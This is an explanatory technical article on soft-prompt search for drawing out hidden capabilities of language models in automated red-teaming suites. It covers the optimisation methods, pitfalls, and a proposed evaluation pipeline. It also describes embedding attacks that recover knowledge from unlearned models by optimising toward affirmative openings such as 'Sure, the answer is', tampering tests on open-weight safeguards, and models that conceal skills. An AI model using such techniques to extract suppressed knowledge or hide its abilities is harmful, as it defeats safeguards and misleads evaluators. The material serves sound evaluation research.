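# Soft-Prompt Search for Hidden Capabilities in Automated Red-Teaming of Language Models

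## Hidden capabilities, automated evaluation suites and soft prompts

Soft-prompt search is a way of testing what a language model can do. Whereas an ordinary prompt is text, a soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that need not correspond to any word. An evaluator feeds these vectors to the model together with the text of a task. The evaluator finds them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments in the direction that lowers a measured error, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The method matters for AI safety because a model can have knowledge or skills that it does not show when asked in plain words. An evaluator who misses one of these hidden, or latent, capabilities may pass a model as harmless when it is not.

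### What a failed prompt leaves open

When a model performs a task on request, the evaluator learns that it can do the task. Failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model may have refused the request, given the right answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, or needed a different wording. Evaluation by prompting therefore sets only a lower bound on capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures must cover more than the capabilities evaluators have demonstrated, though nobody knows how much more.

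*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan's blog post on a paper of the same title by Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. A base model, which has been pre-trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions, correctly worked from 24 to 48 to 16. The benchmark requires the answer to follow four hash signs. The model got no credit because it didn't write that line, and instead generated the question again, this time with the answer 8.

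The same fault can invalidate an entire test. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 0 out of 200. For 167 of the tasks, a program searched the output for a line beginning with the word ANSWER, which the model did not reliably write. Spot-checks found step-by-step reasoning that reached the right result, but they could not establish how many tasks the model could solve, so the researchers rescored it with a second language model that picks out the answer whatever its format. They also warn that when training raises such a model's score, part of the rise may come only from learning to write the required line.

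Format does not explain every poor score. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for lists of facts, gives base models a few worked examples in the prompt, because otherwise missing knowledge could not be distinguished from a misunderstood format. With these examples, the base models did moderately well on format. Instruction tuning improved their format only marginally but raised their factual scores substantially in all three models compared. Something other than format was therefore limiting the base models, but it is unclear from the scores whether tuning brought out facts they already held.

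### Elicitation and the automated suite

Elicitation, in the strict sense, is getting a model to show a capability it already has. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Evaluators write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, sample many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research estimating that such techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. If that is roughly right, an evaluator who skips elicitation may in effect be describing a much weaker model than a determined user will get.

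Not everything on that list is elicitation in the strict sense. For example, a model with a Python interpreter can do sums that the model alone cannot. Official guidance uses the term more loosely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government bodies, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training. It warns that too little elicitation underestimates the model, and that an elicitation procedure that overfits (adapts itself to the particular test) also gives a false estimate. The second warning matters a good deal for soft prompts, because a success created by the procedure itself does not set a lower bound on the model's abilities.

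According to the same guidance, the criteria for judging outputs should always be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. Many evaluators will object that tuning a prompt for each model makes scores incomparable. The guidance's answer is that a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what that model could do with a better one.

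Trying prompts by hand is slow, so evaluators automate the work. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and an automated red-teaming suite is software that does this with little human work for each attempt. A person or a program first proposes a behaviour to look for. The suite then searches for inputs that make the model under evaluation, called the target model, produce it. A grader, which may be a simple program, another language model or a person, decides whether each output shows the behaviour, and the suite reports what it found and how often. The behaviours range from rude replies to the dangerous capabilities whose testing *FUSE* (2026) surveys, including hazardous knowledge, cyber attacks and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). *FUSE* criticises the existing tests because most are tied to one vendor or one capability,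 or produce separate measurements that can't be combined into one profile of a model.

Testers often keep red-teaming and capability evaluation separate. The International Network's guidance covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming. Soft-prompt search combines the two by using an attacker's method to test what a model can do.

### Soft prompts

Understanding soft prompts requires knowing what a language model takes as input. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector that represents the token in all later computation. A text of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix with $n$ rows, one embedding per row. The network's layers process this matrix using billions of learned numbers, called weights, and produce a probability for each possible next token. Researchers call a model frozen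 when they leave all its weights unchanged.

A text prompt can supply only rows from the model's embedding table. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) removes that restriction. Prompting places a prompt $P$ in front of an input $X$ to raise $\Pr_\theta(Y \mid [P; X])$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the desired output $Y$. Finding the best text prompt means choosing among tokens. Lester and colleagues instead made the rows of $P$ free vectors and trained them by gradient descent, while $\theta$ stayed frozen. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of efficient ways to adapt models, describes this step as turning a discrete search problem into a continuous one. The change is useful because gradient descent works on quantities that can change by small amounts, and a choice between two words cannot.

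Lester and colleagues developed the method to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a separate copy for each, a purpose unrelated to safety. For the largest model they used, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, a prompt of five vectors contained 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts at that model size matched retraining every weight. A version of T5 with a soft prompt also beat GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger, when GPT-3 was given text prompts with a few examples.

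The GPT-3 result is an imperfect measure of how much capability text prompts leave hidden. The two models differed in architecture and training data, and the soft prompts had learned from far more labelled examples than a text prompt can hold. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) puts the usual limit for a text prompt at under 50 examples, compared with thousands or millions for a soft prompt. Some of the soft prompts' advantage may therefore come from new information in the examples.

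Soft prompts are one of several methods that adapt a model by training a small number of new parameters, and the differences between these methods matter more to an evaluator than to an engineer. Prefix tuning, proposed by Li and Liang in 2021, also trains vectors, but it places them at every layer of the network, where they override part of what the model would otherwise have computed. Adapters are small trained layers inserted between the frozen ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a compact set of changes and adds them to the weights. Lester and colleagues noted that an adapter changes the function the network applies to its input, whereas a soft prompt leaves that function fixed and changes only the input.

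In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) argues for using soft prompts because a method that alters the internal computation may add a capability that the original model did not have. Passing a test after LoRA training shows that the altered model can do the task, while passing with a soft prompt shows that the unaltered model can do it in response to some input. If the weights are public or might be stolen, an evaluator has good reason to run the LoRA test as well, since an attacker with the weights can retrain them. But the evaluator should not record a success in one test as a success in the other.

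A soft prompt changes only the model's input, and transfer experiments by Lester and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that this limits how much the search can teach the model. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six question sets from other fields. On questions from school textbooks, soft prompts had an F1 score of 66.8 out of 100, compared with 54.3 for full retraining. The gap was much smaller on the other five sets, and full retraining did slightly better on two of them. Lester and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that a soft prompt has less room to memorise the quirks of its training data. It may still memorise some of them, so frozen weights alone do not prove that a capability was there before the search began.

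### From adapting models to evaluating them

Fairness researchers used soft prompts for measurement before capability evaluators did. Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, described their work as the first such use they knew of. They trained eight-vector prompts that made OPT and LLaMA models classify sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They then compared the models' error rates on template sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. They argued that a written prompt could introduce the experimenter's own bias, and that retraining the weights could alter the bias they wanted to measure.

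The models too often classified neutral or positive sentences about homosexual people as negative. This excess was statistically significant in a net seven of eight models with prompts trained on one sentiment dataset, and in a net five with prompts trained on another. The results for age were less consistent across the datasets. The models misclassified sentences about adults as negative less often than sentences about other age groups, but the net count was six models with the first dataset and only two with the second. The results therefore reflected both something stable in the models and the data used to train the prompts. Because training was unstable, the team ran 15 searches for each combination of model and dataset and kept the best five.

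Nordby, an independent researcher, applied the idea to capabilities. He first released his paper in February 2024 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2025. He had four aims for an evaluation method, which explain most of his choices.

Nordby wanted the method to keep working on models far stronger than today's. Hand-written prompts miss more as the range of possible capabilities grows, and a strong model might conceal what it can do. Nordby argues that because gradient descent built the model, the model's machinery must be open to gradient descent, so it cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts. But training adjusted billions of weights over an enormous body of text, and adjusting a few input vectors may not reach a given skill. Nordby also grants that a search can fail because its settings were badly chosen or it stopped too early. A failed soft-prompt search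 is stronger evidence that a capability is absent than a failed text prompt, but it still gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The method also had to be general. Soft prompts qualify because they can in principle convey anything a prompt could, and Nordby tried them on ordinary text, chess and finding paths through a grid. The method had to be quantitative too, so that evaluators could compare models. Nordby built on the observation in the 2021 paper that larger models needed fewer vectors, and proposed a measure he calls conditional distance, which is the smallest number of vectors that brings the error on a task down to a chosen threshold.

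Nordby's last aim was to make the method resistant to misuse, since a tool that draws out dangerous behaviour is also useful to attackers. Soft-prompt search needs white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights or gradients. Companies that sell a model through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface do not offer this, so Nordby saw the main users as the laboratories and the outside evaluators they authorise. This protection no longer applies once a developer publishes the model's weights.

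Nordby's experiments used models of at most 1.1 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, and few other papers address this use of soft prompts directly. Much of the evidence must therefore come from related work on benchmarks, on models trained to forget, and on models deliberately trained to hide a known skill. All of this work bears on two questions. The first is how to build the search into an evaluation suite, which requires turning a proposed behaviour into a target that gradient descent can optimise and a grader can judge. The second is what an evaluator must control for before counting a success as a capability the model already had, since the search itself learns from examples of the answer.

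## How the search for a soft prompt works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can solve a certain kind of arithmetic problem, and has a few hundred problems with answers. She chooses the number of vectors in the soft prompt and their starting values. Her software then repeats many times a cycle that Nordby adopted from Lester and colleagues. It inserts the vectors among the embeddings of a problem, runs the frozen model and measures how far the output probabilities are from the desired answer. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, works back from that error through every layer to the input. For each number in the soft prompt, it calculates how fast the error would change if that number rose slightly. The software then takes one step of gradient descent and moves on to the next problems.

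### The objective and the update rule

Let $P$ be the soft prompt, a matrix with $n$ rows (one per vector) and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of the model's embeddings. Let $D$ be the set of training items. Each item has a task text $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, and a desired output $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The usual error measure, or loss, is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid P,\, E(x),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

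Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with frozen weights $\theta$ gives to the next token, and $y_{<t}$ are the desired tokens before position $t$. A desired token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

Each step then applies

$$P_{k+1} = P_k - \eta\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}(P_k)$$

where $k$ counts the steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_P\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the soft prompt. In practice the software estimates the gradient from a small batch of items at a time.

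During the search, the software supplies the correct earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ even where the model would have written something else. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the answer without those tokens, so a grader still has to check text that the model generates on its own.

A soft prompt of 10 vectors with 4,096 dimensions each has 40,960 trainable numbers. A model with seven billion weights has about 170,000 times as many. The search takes less compute than retraining because it doesn't update the weights, but every step still requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole model.

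*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, calls the soft prompt a weaker optimisation lever than LoRA. The reason it gives is that LoRA has trainable numbers in every layer, while a soft prompt's gradient must cross all the frozen layers before it reaches anything that can change. This raises the risk that an evaluator's search will miss a skill the model has.

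### Choosing the settings

An evaluator first has to decide how many items each soft prompt should serve. The search produces a prompt for a single item if $D$ contains only that item, and otherwise looks for a shared prompt that lowers the average loss across all the items in $D$. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, counted the iterations each kind of search needed before the model got all its training items right. On GSM8K, the small model Gemma-2B-IT needed 154 iterations for a single item and 118 for a set of ten. Qwen1.5-14B, which has about seven times as many weights, needed 6 for a single item and 7 for the set. Sharing a prompt made the search much slower on LongBench, a test of reasoning over long documents, where Gemma needed 12 iterations for a single item and 104 for a set.

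All five models in that study reached full accuracy on their training items, but when Huang and colleagues tested standard soft prompts for general accuracy on GSM8K, Gemma scored only 14.2%. Success with a prompt trained on one item is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence of skill, since tens of thousands of adjustable numbers can easily encode one answer. Evidence of a skill requires a shared prompt that also works on items held out of the search.

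The vectors can go anywhere in the input. In a model that reads from left to right, each position draws only on itself and what comes before it, so vectors can change how the model processes a task only if they come before it, though vectors after the task can still affect what follows them. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, found that ordinary text prompts describing strategies for solving mathematical problems helped more consistently before the problem than after it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, nevertheless placed their vectors after the instruction. They did not optimise the instruction's own embeddings because doing so risked overfitting and worse text.

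Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts of 1 to 150 vectors. They found only marginal gains beyond 20 vectors and a slight loss beyond 100 for the larger models. An evaluator who wants to measure Nordby's conditional distance runs the search at several lengths.

The starting values matter most for small models. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens and the embeddings of the possible answers to a classification task, such as "positive" and "negative". The answer labels worked best and random numbers worst, but the differences vanished at 11 billion parameters. The answer labels are also the most suspect starting point for measuring capability, because they often remained recognisable in the finished prompt, which then partly consisted of a list of permitted answers.

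Other researchers start from neutral or meaningful text. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) repeats the embedding of the word "Category" to fill the required prompt length. *EmbedGrad* (2025) starts from the embeddings of a complete written instruction and adjusts only those. The soft prompt is then identical to the text prompt before the first step, so an evaluator can use any later change in score to measure what the optimisation added to that wording.

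Published step sizes range from 0.3 in the work of Lester and colleagues to 0.00005 in that of Huang and colleagues, a factor of 6,000. The models and optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into steps) differed too, so these numbers are not interchangeable. Schwinn and colleagues compared five optimisers on the same problem and found signed gradient descent the most stable. It replaces the gradient with its sign:

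$$P_{k+1} = P_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}(P_k)\big)$$

Each number in the prompt moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, whatever the size of its gradient, so an occasional huge gradient cannot move the prompt far.

The last setting is when to stop. Lester and colleagues ran up to 30,000 steps and kept the version that scored best on a separate development set. Nordby used a fixed number of steps for each task, from 512 for repeating a string to 4,096 for chess. A longer run does not reliably produce a better prompt, and the final version is not always the best. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised shared prompts, those from the last iteration succeeded less often than earlier ones in every setting they tried. Evaluators should therefore save versions along the way and choose among them on items they will not use for the final score, because choosing the best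 of many versions on the scored items inflates the result.

### Conditional soft prompts

A shared soft prompt normally uses the same vectors for every item, which is awkward when the training data mix good and bad performance. For example, a large collection of chess games contains moves by both beginners and masters, and a prompt optimised to predict all of them steers the model towards something like average play.

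Nordby's conditional soft prompts let the vectors vary with facts about the example, which he calls conditions. A small neural network takes the conditions and produces a vector, and each vector in the prompt has its own network. For the $i$-th vector, and with $c$ as the list of conditions,

$$p_i(c) = W_i^{(2)}\,\mathrm{Mish}\big(W_i^{(1)}c + b_i^{(1)}\big) + b_i^{(2)}$$

The matrix $W_i^{(1)}$ and the offsets $b_i^{(1)}$ turn the conditions into 128 intermediate values. Mish, a smooth non-linear function, transforms these values, and $W_i^{(2)}$ and $b_i^{(2)}$ turn the result into a vector of the length the target model expects. Backpropagation now continues through the vectors into these small networks and adjusts their matrices and offsets, while the target model stays frozen.

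In the chess task, the conditions were the players' ratings. The search trained on games from one month of the Lichess database, and Nordby evaluated the result on the next month's games. After such a search, an evaluator can enter a high rating to request strong moves, or vary the rating to see whether the quality of play changes with it.

The pathfinding task works similarly. The model receives a small grid with a start, a goal and blocked squares, and must output a series of moves, or the letter U if no route exists. The training routes included detours and attempts to leave the grid. Nordby supplied the numbers of wasted and invalid moves as conditions, so one can request a direct route by setting both to zero.

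Making the soft prompt depend on a condition, such as a quality rating, lets evaluators build tasks from recorded behaviour of uneven quality. The idea comes from decision transformers, models that learn from past behaviour labelled with its outcome and are then asked for a good outcome. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, is the more familiar tool for such a task, but with conditions the ordinary cross-entropy loss is enough. Nordby grants that a fixed soft prompt plus a rating written in plain tokens could often do the same, and he did not compare the two. He claims his method is more convenient because the evaluator doesn't have to find a textual format for each condition.

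Generating the vectors with a small network requires more trainable values than training them directly. With one condition and 4,096 dimensions, the network for a single vector has 528,640 trainable values, about 129 times as many as the vector. The target model still receives only the resulting vectors, and a rating contains no information about the right move. But if an evaluator used a description of the chess position as the condition, the small network could work out part of the answer before the target model received anything.

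### What the search should aim for

Cross-entropy needs a target text, and the obvious choice is a reference answer, which gives the search a precise signal for every token. Because the optimisation then uses the answers, the evaluator must later show that the soft prompt does not simply encode them.

Schwinn and colleagues avoided this when they tested models that developers had trained to forget certain information. For TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious content, their target was always "Sure, the answer is". For questions about Harry Potter, they used affirmative openings that GPT-4 had written and that did not contain the answers. The search made the model likely to begin a reply, but the model had to supply the rest, so any correct and specific fact that followed could not have come from the target text. However, this kind of search optimizes only for the opening words. It suits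 knowledge that a model has but does not normally reveal, but it does not help the model carry out a difficult calculation once the reply has begun.

Many capabilities have no single correct output. Many different programs can pass the same tests, for example, and the evaluator has only a grader that returns pass or fail. The evaluator cannot backpropagate through such a grader, because a tiny change in the soft prompt usually leaves the verdict unchanged. Instead, the evaluator can either try out prompts without gradients or use reinforcement learning.

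The model for gradient-free search is *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, in which Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) optimised soft prompts for RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in missing words. Their prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 dimensions, or 51,200 numbers, far too many for trial and error. They therefore searched over a list $z$ of only 500 numbers and computed the prompt as

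$$P = P_0 + Az$$

where $P_0$ is a starting prompt and $A$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads the 500 numbers over all 51,200. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES drew 20 candidates for $z$ from a bell-shaped distribution, scored them, and shifted the distribution towards the better ones. A budget of 8,000 calls to the model allowed 400 such rounds.

With few labelled examples, this search outperformed both soft prompts trained by gradient descent and full retraining. The tasks were classifications with one-word outputs, so the result may not carry over to long answers. The algorithm accepts pass/fail scores, but Sun and colleagues used cross-entropy by default because accuracy is a sparse signal. A prompt that raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.4 may not improve accuracy at all. Their setup required an interface that accepts vectors and returns the model's scores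 for candidate words, which a text-only service does not provide.

Later methods vary the same idea. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a successor, BBTv2, that optimises vectors at every layer, which makes it less useful to an evaluator who wants to alter only the input. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) covers two newer methods. ZOPO estimates the gradient from scores, and InstructZero uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to decide what to try next.

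*SecP-Tuning* (2025) still uses CMA-ES, in this case to tune prompts on private data. It applies the same projection to fewer dimensions, because gradient-free search typically converges worse as dimensions increase. Compute is also a limit, since each candidate prompt requires a full run of the model, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. All these methods are meant to improve task performance, so capability evaluators would be using them for a new purpose.

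### Rewards and reasoning tasks

Reinforcement learning makes better use of white-box access. Xu and colleagues used it to train soft prompts for frozen Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One of their algorithms, GRPO, samples four solutions to each problem with the same soft prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one solution is correct, it scores 1.73 and the other three score −0.58 each. GRPO then changes the soft prompt to make the correct solution's tokens more probable and the other solutions' tokens less probable. The gradient passes through the model's token probabilities, so the grader only has to supply the rewards.

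If all four solutions fail, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the search. This seriously limits the discovery of hidden capabilities, because search with a pass/fail reward can strengthen a skill that appears occasionally but not one that never appears in the samples. A good starting prompt is therefore important. Xu and colleagues started from text prompts written by GPT-5.4, each with a different strategy, such as setting up equations or splitting a problem into cases. To keep the prompts from all converging on one strategy, they added a small reward for solutions that a classifier could trace to the soft prompt that produced them. They call the full method IMAX.

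Their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, show both the strength and the limit of the approach:

| Model and treatment | At least one of four solutions correct | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, unmodified | 52.0% | 30.0% |
| with the starting text prompts | 51.2% | 27.5% |
| with soft prompts (GRPO and IMAX) | 69.2% | 50.5% |
| with all weights retrained (GRPO) | 69.2% | 59.8% |
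| Qwen3-8B-Base, unmodified | 58.6% | 33.7% |
| with the starting text prompts | 59.8% | 33.6% |
| with soft prompts (GRPO and IMAX) | 67.2% | 41.0% |
| with all weights retrained (GRPO) | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The text prompts alone gave almost no benefit here, so the gain came from the optimisation. With soft prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model solved as many problems within four attempts as it did after retraining, but less reliably. The larger model solved fewer problems with soft prompts than after retraining, and was also less reliable.

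The paper's own table does not support one of its headline gains. The text reports that soft prompts raised the smallest model's score on AMC, another competition set, from 46.0% to 69.2%. In the table, 46.0% is the retrained model's score, and the unmodified model already scored 68.2%.

The comparison with reference answers may matter more to evaluators. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 32.9% without a soft prompt, 28.5% with one trained on worked solutions and 40.3% with one trained by reward. A search on reference answers could therefore have led an evaluator to underestimate this model. The worked solutions may have led the model to work in a style that suited it badly. Xu and colleagues conclude that it is important to train on the model's own attempts.

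These experiments involve long chains of reasoning, but the Qwen3 models were base versions that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Nordby's pathfinding task requires several correct moves in a row, but the model writes them all in one output and gets no feedback between moves. None of this work has a model use tools or act over many turns, as evaluators now do when testing for skills such as hacking. Success in such tasks may depend on hundreds of earlier decisions, and a pass/fail reward at the end would be a much weaker signal than in a mathematics problem.

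### When the optimisation fails

A search can fail even when a good soft prompt exists. Nordby saw the clearest instability in an easy task, making a model repeat a given string endlessly. The loss sometimes jumped or rose again during training. Using batches of 256 examples, eight times as large as in his other tasks, only partly fixed this.

A longer prompt can end up with a higher loss than a shorter one, even though it has more freedom and ought to do about as well or better. In pathfinding, the model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 0.544 with 16 vectors and 0.588 with 64. Nordby thinks overfitting is unlikely and suspects that he stopped too early, because most of the loss curves for larger models were still falling when his computing budget ran out. He also used the same step size for every length, though the best settings may change with length. Differences in loss between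 prompt lengths can therefore partly reflect how well each search went.

Adding terms to the loss can help or harm the search. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the prompt's vectors at regular distances from one another. A weight of 1 cut the search for a single GSM8K item on Gemma from 154 iterations to 88, but with a weight of 10 the loss oscillated and the search never converged.

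Repeating the search from different starting points guards against an unlucky start, and some methods require it. Xu and colleagues list dependence on the starting prompts as a limitation of their method, and expect to have to redesign those prompts for each new field. But repetition does not catch every failure. Lester and colleagues also tried versions of T5 that had learned only to fill gaps in damaged text, and whose training outputs always began with a special marker. On many tasks, soft prompts never got the mid-sized versions to produce a permitted answer, so those versions scored 0%. Three separate runs at each size gave nearly the same results, which an evaluator might have taken as proof that the models could not do the tasks. However, the smallest model did better than three larger ones, and the failed outputs were mostly empty or copied from the input, which pointed to a fault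 in the set-up. After further training on ordinary text, soft prompts worked reliably at every size.

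## Fitting the search into an automated red-teaming suite

A researcher who runs one search can read the outputs and notice a faulty set-up, but nobody reads most of the outputs in a suite that runs hundreds of searches, so the surrounding software has to catch such faults. Nordby proposed soft-prompt search as one part of an automated evaluation suite, but he tested only the search, on tasks he had set up himself. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, describe a working suite with many of the necessary parts, including an attack on embeddings. They built it to test whether the safeguards of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, survive deliberate interference.

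### A pipeline in seven stages

A single pipeline can combine Nordby's tasks with the structure of an automated red-teaming suite. Most of its parts have precedents, but the combination is a proposal that still needs testing.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | A suspected capability | A task format, a pass rule and a threshold | Nordby defined task formats; the pass rule and threshold are proposals |
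| Task items and splits | The specification | Separate items for the search, for choosing settings and for the final score | Nordby scored on unseen data; the three-way split is ordinary machine-learning practice |
| Text-prompt baseline | The target model and the items for choosing settings | The best text prompt | A proposal; Nordby compared with no prompt |
| Soft-prompt search | The target model's gradients and the search items | Vectors and a record of the loss | Nordby |
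| Generation from input embeddings | The vectors and the held-out items | Answers the model writes on its own | Nordby, for sample outputs |
| Grading | The answers and the pass rule | A verdict on each item | Hossain and colleagues, for refusals and general ability |
| Report | All scores and settings | A finding and the attempts behind it | Hossain and colleagues store standard scores; the list of failed searches is a proposal |

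Nordby's pathfinding task is a convenient example because it is harmless and easy to check. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model can plan a route through a grid although it fails when asked in words. Her specification keeps Nordby's 8-by-8 grids and his answer format. A route passes if a program that follows its moves reaches the goal without entering a blocked square or leaving the grid. Before seeing any results, she also sets the share of grids the model must solve to count as having the skill, say 80%. Nordby set no such threshold because his tasks had no natural one, and he reported losses instead. For a dangerous skill, the threshold should come from the decision that depends on the result, such as whether a developer may release the model.

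A program can generate and solve grids, so items are easy to produce in large numbers. The evaluator divides them into the three sets, keeping all reflections and rotations of a grid in the same set. These are practically the same puzzle, and a purely random division could put a near-copy of a training grid in another set. If experts have to write the questions, items are the scarcest input. The three sets may then have to share a few hundred questions, and a small final set leaves the score uncertain.

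The evaluator next tries her best text prompts, which explain the notation and include a few solved grids. Nordby's comparison with no prompt makes the search look more powerful than it is. His 410-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.69 on pathfinding without a soft prompt and 0.544 with 16 vectors. But answers use only six letters, one for each of the four directions plus D for arrival and U for unsolvable. If the loss is an average over those letters, a model that picked among the six at random would have a loss of 1.79. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format, which a sentence of instructions could also convey.

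During the search, the suite launches runs with several prompt lengths and starting points, saves versions and records the loss. It also needs a category for unfinished searches, because recording only success and failure would have counted some of Nordby's unfinished searches as failures. A search that is still improving at its last step should go back into the queue with more steps.

The software gives the model a held-out grid and the vectors, with the conditions set to request a direct route. The model then writes its moves one token at a time without seeing any of the correct answer. Nordby generated his sample outputs using top-p sampling with a value of 0.7, so at each step the software chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. The evaluator can choose another rule, but she needs to use the same one for the text prompts, because otherwise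 a difference in sampling could look like a difference in elicitation.

In Nordby's chess task, the grader is the program that follows the moves, and a low loss cannot replace it. With 1,024 vectors, the loss of his 160-million-parameter model fell from 2.40 to 0.91, yet even the best-scoring model struggled to write valid moves. A suite that reported only the loss would have recorded a large gain in chess without showing this problem.

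Finally, the report gives the share of held-out grids solved with the best text prompt and with the soft prompt, the number of vectors in the soft prompt, and the number of searches that succeeded, failed or never finished. If the soft prompt passes the threshold, the evaluator can say that the unaltered model solves such grids given some input. She still has to test how much of the skill the search supplied. If every search fails, she can report only how many searches failed and with what settings. Listing the settings helps the next evaluator decide what to try.

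### Where the targets come from

The pipeline began with a suspicion that the model could find routes. Gradient descent needs a loss defined by a target, so someone or something has to propose the capability before the search can start. Soft-prompt search on its own can therefore confirm only capabilities that are already suspected, and how much a suite discovers depends largely on where its targets come from.

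The simplest source of tasks is a fixed list, which lets an evaluator run the same tests on every model and checkpoint (a version of a model saved during or after training) and compare the results. Ready-made lists exist for some hazards. WMDP, which TamperBench can use, is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. However, a list covers only what its compilers thought of. The target model may also have been trained on its items, in which case the search could bring out remembered answers instead of a skill.

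A language model can extend the list. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model then works out what would count as an example, drafts varied scenarios, holds the conversations and scores the transcripts. A person still chooses the behaviour, but no longer has to write each test. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) turned a psychology manual into a list of aberrant behaviours, which they used for some of the targets in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. An evaluator could draw a broad list of skills from a syllabus or a catalogue of professional examinations in the same way.

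Searching for skills is harder to automate than searching for conversational behaviours. A grader can often recognise an insult or a false claim in a transcript without a reference answer, but the search for a skill needs either correct answers to train on or a reliable test of success. A model can quickly propose a skill such as designing electronic filters, but if it also writes the questions and gets a fifth of the answers wrong, the search will optimise towards the errors. Model-written proposals are therefore most useful in fields such as programming, mathematics and route planning, where a separate program can check the answer.

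Unsupervised search tries to do without a named target. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post from the MATS research programme of winter 2024, describes a method that works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. It adds a vector $v$ to the activations of an early layer and adjusts the vector to change a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, this amounts to

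$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = R}\;\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_t(v)-h_t(0)\big\rVert^{p}$$

Here $h_t(v)$ is the later layer's activations at token position $t$ with the vector added, and $h_t(0)$ is the same activations without it. The constant $R$ fixes the vector's length, and a larger $p$ concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Random vectors of the same length usually do little more than rephrase the output, so a vector with a large effect for its size probably acts on something the network uses in its later computation.

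On a harmless skill, arithmetic, the method used a single prompt to find a vector that made Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small model, write out its reasoning step by step. With this vector, the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. Nobody had supplied an answer or named step-by-step reasoning as the goal.

However, someone has to read the outputs to learn what each vector does. Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt for a larger model, most only rephrased the usual reply. The length $R$ also has to be chosen carefully, since a vector that is too short changes nothing of interest and one that is too long produces gibberish. The post also reports that the method failed to detect some of the subtler behaviours planted in test models. Its evaluation was mostly qualitative, so it doesn't show what share of a model's hidden skills the method would find.

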